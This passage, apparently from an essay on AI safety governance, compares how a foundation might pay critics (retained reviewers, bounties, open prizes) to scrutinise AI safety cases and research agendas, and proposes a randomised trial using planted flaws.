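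But Ana and Ben can earn more by cheating. If they both call every objection unsound without reading it, they get $94 each time, compared with an average of $80 for honest work. They don't need to discuss it first, because once Ana suspects that Ben isn't reading, "unsound" is her best answer too.

The incentive to read is also tiny. Even if Ben is honest, Ana loses only 47 cents per objection by answering "unsound" without reading it. To make an hour of reading at $50 worthwhile, the foundation would have to multiply all the payments by more than 100. It could then subtract a large fixed sum to control the cost, but an honest reviewer who disagreed with her partner might owe thousands of dollars.

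The method also works badly for the reviewer a funder most wants to hear from. Suppose Ana understands an objection that she expects Ben to miss. If she thinks there is less than about a 31 per cent chance that he will call it sound, she earns more by hiding her opinion.

A simpler check is to mix in objections that the foundation already knows to be sound or unsound, and to pay reviewers partly for judging those correctly. A reviewer who calls everything unsound will misjudge the sound ones. The test objections should be about as difficult to judge as the real ones, and the foundation needs enough of them to keep reviewers from recognising them.

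### Three ways to spend $50,000 on a safety case

We can now compare whole schemes, including the cost of judging, using invented figures. An expert critic's time costs $50 an hour, as before, and a judge's costs $100.

With retained reviewers, the foundation pays five people $6,000 each for three weeks of work, for a total of $30,000. It spends another $10,000 on 100 hours of judging, including meetings where reviewers explain their objections. The last $10,000 pays each reviewer for one more week to examine the company's answers.

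If the foundation offers a bounty, it first has to pay for reviewing the submissions. Suppose 300 people each send in an objection and 30 are sound. Reading all 300 for 20 minutes each costs $10,000. A reader who is right 77 per cent of the time passes about 85 of the 300, and spending an hour on each of those costs another $8,500. That leaves $31,500, enough for two bounties of $15,000 and a few small rewards. The bounties need to be about that large because the expert in the earlier example would only break even at a bounty of $11,100.

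With an open prize, the foundation offers $35,000 and receives 60 entries. It spends the other $15,000 on judging, at two and a half hours per entry. Under the simple contest model, each entrant would work between 11 and 12 hours for a single prize of this size.

| | Retained reviewers | Bounty | Open prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for critics | $40,000 | Up to $31,500 | $35,000 |
| Triage and judging | 100 hours, $10,000 | 185 hours, $18,500 | 150 hours, $15,000 |
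| Expert work it could pay for | 800 hours by 5 people | At most 630 hours | About 690 hours by 60 people |
| If there is no serious flaw | Five reports on what the reviewers checked | Most of the reward money is left over | The best of the weak objections win |

The amount of work is fairly similar, so the choice depends more on the kind of flaw in the safety case. Suppose the main defeater lies in the company's private test records, and a reviewer with access has a 30 per cent chance of finding it in three weeks. With five such reviewers, the chance that at least one finds it is 83 per cent. Contest entrants who have only the published document have almost no chance, however many enter.

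Now suppose that anyone can find the flaw in the published text, but only by approaching the argument from an unusual direction. If each of the five retained reviewers has a 5 per cent chance of finding it, there is a 23 per cent chance that at least one will. If each of the 60 contest entrants has a 3 per cent chance, there is an 84 per cent chance that at least one will. A judge who recognises a good objection only 77 per cent of the time would lower both figures by about a quarter. However, a retained reviewer can go back to the judge and explain, whereas a contest entrant usually gets one attempt.

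If the foundation limited the bounty to flaws that a judge can reproduce, it would spend much less on sorting submissions and rarely pay for a mistaken critique. If it offered the bounty for critiques of disputed inferences, it would spend more than a third of its money on sorting and might still reject the best submission.

Most safety cases rely heavily on evidence that the company can't publish in full, so keeping reviewers on retainer seems the best main approach. The same applies to risk reports, where METR's most useful objections often came from reading private drafts and getting answers from staff. Somebody other than the company should choose and pay the reviewers, as in Gujarat, where auditors were chosen and paid through the central fund. A small bounty for reproducible mistakes could supplement the reviewers' work.

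A safety framework is different because the whole document is public and much of it consists of promises. If a critic says a threshold has two possible meanings, a judge can usually confirm this in a few minutes by asking whether some model would cross it on one reading but not the other. A bounty of a few hundred dollars for each such ambiguity would probably work well. It wouldn't help much in determining whether the company has set its thresholds too high, because experts would have to debate that.

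### The same money for a research agenda

Critics of a research agenda have few private records to examine because most of the work hasn't happened yet, so three weeks of access would help them less than it helps critics of a safety case. The foundation could instead spend $30,000 on hiring 15 reviewers for a week each and the other $20,000 on discussions and judging.

A bounty would be a poor choice because nobody can verify that an untested method will fail on AI systems that don't exist. The researchers who wrote the agenda may understand it best, but they have a reason to reject objections to it. An outside judge would have to rule on the kind of question that the researchers in Baig and colleagues' study disagreed about because their expectations differed.

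An open prize is better suited to an agenda, since a fatal objection may come from another field. To avoid paying contest prices for ideas that critics already had, the foundation could divide the $50,000 like this:

- $10,000 to ask ten experts what they already think is wrong with the agenda and pay them $1,000 each to write it up
- $15,000 in prizes for anyone else, after publishing the experts' objections so that entrants don't repeat them
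- $10,000 for 100 hours of judging, enough for the ten write-ups and 30 entries
- $15,000 for the critics behind the three best objections to develop them further, in discussion with the agenda's authors

Publishing the experts' objections first could discourage skilled people from entering, as early solutions did in Liu and colleagues' study. That matters less if the prize is for objections the experts missed, but the foundation would need to say so clearly. The last $15,000 may be the most useful, because the people who wrote the agenda can easily dismiss an objection that nobody has worked out in detail. Critics could spend it on a small experiment or on showing that the obvious fixes fail, as Christiano asked his entrants to do.

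### A trial with planted flaws

A randomised trial could test many of these guesses. Researchers would write several short safety cases, each with supporting test records, ten surface mistakes and one planted defeater of the main inference. They would first try the documents on a few unpaid experts and adjust the difficulty until about 30 per cent found the defeater within two days.

To measure effort, the researchers could recruit critics for a two-day job at $800 and only then assign them to groups at random. Half would receive a flat $800. The other half would receive $400 for taking part, plus a bonus for depth set to average $400. If the bonus raised the share who found the defeater from 30 to 50 per cent, a trial with 93 critics in each group would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Paying the critics would cost about $149,000.

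Finding 186 suitable people would be harder than finding the money. The researchers could include doctoral students and have each critic examine two documents, but they might then learn little about the few most experienced critics. If they switch a critic from the bonus to the flat fee between documents, they should also allow for the effect of the change, since the online workers in Yin and colleagues' experiment did worse when their bonus fell.

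Bounties and prizes need a different design, because much of their effect comes from who decides to take part. The researchers could randomly assign documents, rather than people, to payment schemes. With 12 safety cases and $10,000 for each, four could go to retained reviewers, four to a bounty and four to an open prize, for a total of $120,000. Planting three defeaters in each document would give 12 under each scheme. That is enough to detect a difference between ten defeaters found and two, but not between seven and five. The researchers should include the cost of triage in the $10,000 for each safety case, or the bounty will look better than it is.

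The researchers could test candour at the same time. A random half of the critics would learn that the company had hired them and might offer more work, and the rest would learn that a foundation had hired them. After submitting their reports, all the critics would privately tell the researchers about any serious doubts they had left out. If the critics hired by the company found as many defeaters as the others but left more out of their reports, the most likely explanation would be that they were less candid. Some critics might not admit to leaving anything out, so the trial would probably understate the problem.

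The finished critiques would also be a good way to test judges. People and AI models who didn't know which flaws the researchers had planted could rate every objection, and the researchers could measure how often they accepted sound objections and rejected unsound ones. A panel would have to assess any objection that didn't match a planted flaw, since some of these will identify real flaws. The results would replace the borrowed figures of 77 and 60 per cent with figures for criticism of safety cases.

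The critics would need to know that a document might contain deliberate errors, and some would search for those instead of reading as they normally would. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones, because whoever plants a flaw has to understand it first. The trial could still show which payment works better on planted flaws, but not how often paid critics would find a flaw that the company, the researchers and the judges had not thought of.
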